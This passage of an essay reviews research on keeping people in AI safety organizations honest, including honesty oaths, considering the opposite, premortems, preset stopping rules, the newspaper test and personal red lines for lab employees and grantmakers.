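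This flexibility brings back some of the problem Yudkowsky wanted to avoid, because a biased person still has to guess how others would react and may imagine that everyone would understand. *Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a different objection, that people place more trust in someone who abhors lying than in someone who avoids it to protect a reputation. In a comment about six years after the original essay, Christiano still broadly endorsed his test but wrote that his attempts to justify ordinary moral norms purely by their results had involved "some motivated cognition".

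### When the rule is wrong

A person who never breaks a rule will sometimes do harm by following it. For example, an employee might honour a confidentiality agreement while the company hides a dangerous test result.

Yudkowsky accepts that cautious people give up some good acts. His example is someone who passes up a chance to steal a loaf of bread that would have helped them more than it hurt the merchant. He also calls it a dodge to answer the philosophers' question of whether to kill one person if this is certain to save five by saying that no human can be that certain, because the world does force hard choices on people. Any legal system, for instance, has to settle in practice how many innocent people it will jail to catch the guilty.

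People can limit the harm a strict rule can do by writing narrow exceptions in advance, as whistleblower laws do when they allow disclosures to particular officials. They can also agree to break the rule only if someone with nothing to gain approves. Rules that suit the person following them deserve suspicion. Someone who says they never discuss their employer's business may be principled, but the rule also protects their job.

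A good argument for a rule doesn't ensure that people follow it. In the 2008 essay, Yudkowsky mentioned "stealing from banks to fund my altruistic projects" as something he didn't do. The essay was well known among effective altruists long before FTX collapsed, but it didn't stop Bankman-Fried.

### Promising to be honest about one thing

General moral reminders failed when researchers repeated the original experiments, and a journal retracted the best-known study of signing a form at the top. Honesty oaths have done better. In 2024, Janis Zickfeld and a large international team published a trial of 21 oaths. The team included Nina Mazar, who had worked on both earlier studies. *Do honesty oaths really make us behave honestly?* (Young, 2025) describes the trial.

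More than 21,000 people in Britain and the United States earned money by sorting numbers online, then reported their income and paid 35% tax on what they reported. There was no penalty for under-reporting. The researchers gave each person one of the oaths or, in the control group, none. About a quarter of all participants under-reported, and almost a third of those claimed to have earned nothing.

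In a study of honesty oaths, the most effective one committed people to honestly reporting their final income from a sorting task. It cut the share of tax lost to 11.6%, from 21% in the control group, according to IESE Business School's *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior* (2025). The next best oath stated that misreporting income was forbidden. Eleven oaths made no difference, and most of these appealed to character or vague social duties, such as "I am an honest person" and "Honesty fosters trust in society". Warnings about guilt didn't work either.

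On average, people who took an oath reported 3.9 percentage points more of their income than people who didn't, and the most effective oath raised the share reported by 8.5 points. Two of the oaths, including the most effective one, worked better when people typed out the words than when they ticked a box. Taking the oath just before reporting seemed to help slightly more than taking it earlier, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

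The researchers think clear wording makes it harder for people to justify a lie to themselves, which makes a specific oath a natural defence against euphemism. An accountant can call a treatment "aggressive" and still feel honest, but that is harder after typing an oath that the figures include every loss.

Smaller studies suggest that oaths have a limited effect on honesty. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* found only a small average effect (d = -0.13), and in one of its experiments the oath made people less honest. In *Do truth-telling oaths improve honesty in crowd-working?*, online workers who took an oath were less likely to tell the biggest possible lie, but about as likely to shirk as those who didn't take one.

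*Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?* tested an oath on future managers who could send a false message to another player. The oath reduced the share of dishonest messages from 56% to 41%, which fell just short of statistical significance even on a one-sided test. It cut selfish lies by more than half but had much less effect on lies that benefited both players. This difference is the most worrying result for mission-driven organizations, because someone who lies for a cause usually thinks everyone will benefit. An oath may therefore be least effective against the lies an AI safety organization most needs to prevent.

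An employee who reports test results could type "this summary includes every test the model failed" just before sending them. A grantmaker could write "I have listed every financial and personal tie I have to this applicant" before recommending a grant. Anyone who wrote either sentence and left something out would be lying. But people in the trial took their oath once, for a task they had never done. Army officers routinely signed for training that never took place, and an oath that staff type every day might become just as meaningless.

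### Looking for reasons to be wrong

In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) found that prompting people to consider the opposite possibility corrected bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. They ran two experiments, one on how people weigh new evidence about social issues and one on how they test impressions of someone's personality.

Later results have been mixed. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* explains that the technique may work simply because people who consider two opposing answers average them, or feel less certain and choose something in the middle. This helps someone whose first view was too extreme, but it moves someone who was right further from the truth.

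Considering the opposite mainly guards against the limits of one's own viewpoint. An employee who believes a model is ready for release could write down which result would show that it isn't, then check whether anyone has looked for that result. A grantmaker impressed by a progress report could ask how they would judge it if it came from a group they disliked.

Training can teach the same habit. In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) had business students in Paris play a detective video game for about 90 minutes. The game taught players to search for evidence against their theories and showed them how biased their own choices had been. In a separate class, the students worked through a business case modelled on the Challenger launch. Each student played the head of a car-racing team and had to decide whether to race on a cold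 day. Only students who compared two graphs could see that the engine was almost certain to fail.

Most students wrongly chose to race, but the share was lower among those who had already played the training game (59%) than among those who hadn't (72%). Nobody had told them that the game and the case were connected. The students picked their own training dates, so this wasn't a randomized trial, but the gap remained when comparing only those who trained within a few days before or after the case. The benefit wasn't clearly smaller six or seven weeks after training.

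Longer courses may do more. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Debias Reasoning* (Bishop et al., 2026) found large reductions in several biases (d above 0.80) after a semester of training, and the reductions lasted up to 16 months. But someone who reasons better about evidence may still be dishonest about it.

A third technique, the premortem, asks a team to imagine that its plan has already failed and to explain why. The psychologist Gary Klein, who popularized it in 2007, said research had found that it improved people's ability to identify reasons correctly by 30%. Collins points out in *The premortem* that people in the research listed about 30% more reasons, and that the researchers never checked whether those reasons were good.

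Better evidence comes from a 2016 study of 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, which Collins also describes. Teams had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. Compared with teams that brainstormed, teams that did a premortem found more risks that experts rated as both creative and plausible, and they proposed better changes to the plan. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) describe a much smaller experiment with 53 students, in which a premortem lowered confidence in a cybersecurity plan. In a second experiment, they detected no difference between doing a premortem alone and doing it in a group.

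A premortem may worsen people's mistakes about causes, even though it asks what could go wrong before they have anyone to blame. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports four studies with 2,345 people who were predicting sports results, setting health goals or solving anagrams. Premortems reduced overconfidence, but people also blamed more of their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as bad luck. They were no more likely to do anything to improve their results.

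A safety team could adapt the exercise by imagining that, a year from now, the public has learned that the team misled it about a model. A grantmaker could imagine a grant that ended in scandal. Each participant would have to include at least one of their own decisions among the causes. This requirement is a guess at how to fix the problem, and it needs to be tested separately.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

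A stopping condition should help against the slippery slope because it gives people a fixed standard to compare themselves with, instead of last month's slightly lower one. The evidence suggests that how well it works depends a great deal on who sets it and who applies it.

Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, asked senior executives to decide whether to abandon a failing new product. The executives were strongly biased towards carrying on. Giving them better information didn't help much, and neither did having them write their own stopping rule at launch. Committing them to a preset rule worked better, and bringing in a new person to make the decision worked slightly better still, but no method removed the bias completely.

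Even a rule set by someone else can backfire when results fall just short of it. In *The goal is attainable*, Liang (2021) gave 128 MBA students a similar case. All of the students learned that the product's market share had slipped to 23.75%, and some also learned that it had to hold at least 25%. Those who knew the minimum saw the result as less bad and were more likely to continue with the product. Bringing in a new decision-maker didn't prevent this. Liang argues that the minimum had become a goal that seemed within reach. The students who overstated their scores in the word game had usually just missed their goal too.

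This was a single classroom exercise, but it suggests that people should decide beforehand how to handle a near miss. A lab team could agree to move the launch date if a model fails a certain test by any margin, and to let someone outside the team decide what happens next. A grantmaker could write down what would end a grant and ask a colleague who hadn't recommended it to decide whether to renew it.

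### Popular advice without direct tests

In the newspaper test, people imagine their decision reported on the front page. Christiano's rule is similar, but it covers whether others would have trusted the person in the first place as well as how they would react afterwards. The newspaper test should help most against euphemism, because a reporter won't use the organization's preferred words. An OpenAI manager might have been comfortable with "exit paperwork" but less so with "company threatens to cancel staff's earned shares unless they keep quiet".

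The headline test can mislead, because embarrassing conduct isn't always wrong and a serious breach can make a dull story. A believer in the mission may also imagine a sympathetic reporter, so it is probably better to write the headline that a hostile but accurate reporter would choose. For example, a grantmaker considering a grant to a close friend's organization could write a headline that mentions the friendship.

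Talking to an outside confidant should help people see past the limits of their own viewpoint. The closest evidence is discouraging, since *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports that committing to another person had no effect on dishonesty, but making a commitment to someone is different from asking for their opinion. The experiments with executives give some indirect support, because people who hadn't launched the product were better judges of it.

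In AI safety, the obvious confidants are often colleagues, housemates or people who hope for a grant from the same funder. A better choice would be someone outside the field who owns no AI shares and is willing to disagree with them. An employee should work out in advance what they may disclose. They can often describe the ethical problem without revealing technical secrets, and a lawyer can advise them in confidence on the rest. A grantmaker could consult someone who funds an unrelated cause.

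Savings reduce what a person stands to lose by noticing an ethical question, though they don't help the person notice it. They may also counter a mistaken explanation people give for their own actions, "I had no choice". An employee could keep enough cash for several months without pay, avoid living in housing that depends on the job, and make no plans that rely on shares they haven't yet received. A grantmaker who hopes to work at a lab could make sure they would be financially secure if they offended the lab and lost that chance.

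Savings may not help the richest employees much. Someone with $10 million in the bank can afford to quit but may find it hard to give up another $50 million in shares. Still, people can act on principle even when it is very expensive. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement even though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth.

Some people advise anyone joining a lab to write down beforehand which events would make them object publicly or leave. In theory, this also guards against the slippery slope, because a newcomer doesn't yet have friends, shares or a reputation to protect there. ESCP, a European business school, similarly recommends announcing a project's largest acceptable loss beforehand, so that people who later stop are less likely to be accused of inconsistency.

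In the most closely related experiment, executives who wrote their own stopping rules did little better than those without any, so writing the rules in a private note is probably not enough. The employee could give a copy to a confidant and ask them to compare it with what has happened every six months. The confidant can't make the employee resign, but can ask for an explanation.

Personal rules also have to describe something another person could check. "I will leave if the company stops caring about safety" depends entirely on the employee's later judgement. "I will object in writing if we release a model that failed a test we promised to pass, and leave if we then hide the failure" is much harder to reinterpret. Before making a first grant, a grantmaker could decide to stop funding any evaluator that removes a serious finding at a lab's request without telling readers that it removed something.

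People should still be able to change their red lines, since someone who has never worked at a lab will get some of them wrong. They should write down the new line and the reason for it and show both to the confidant before the old line becomes inconvenient.
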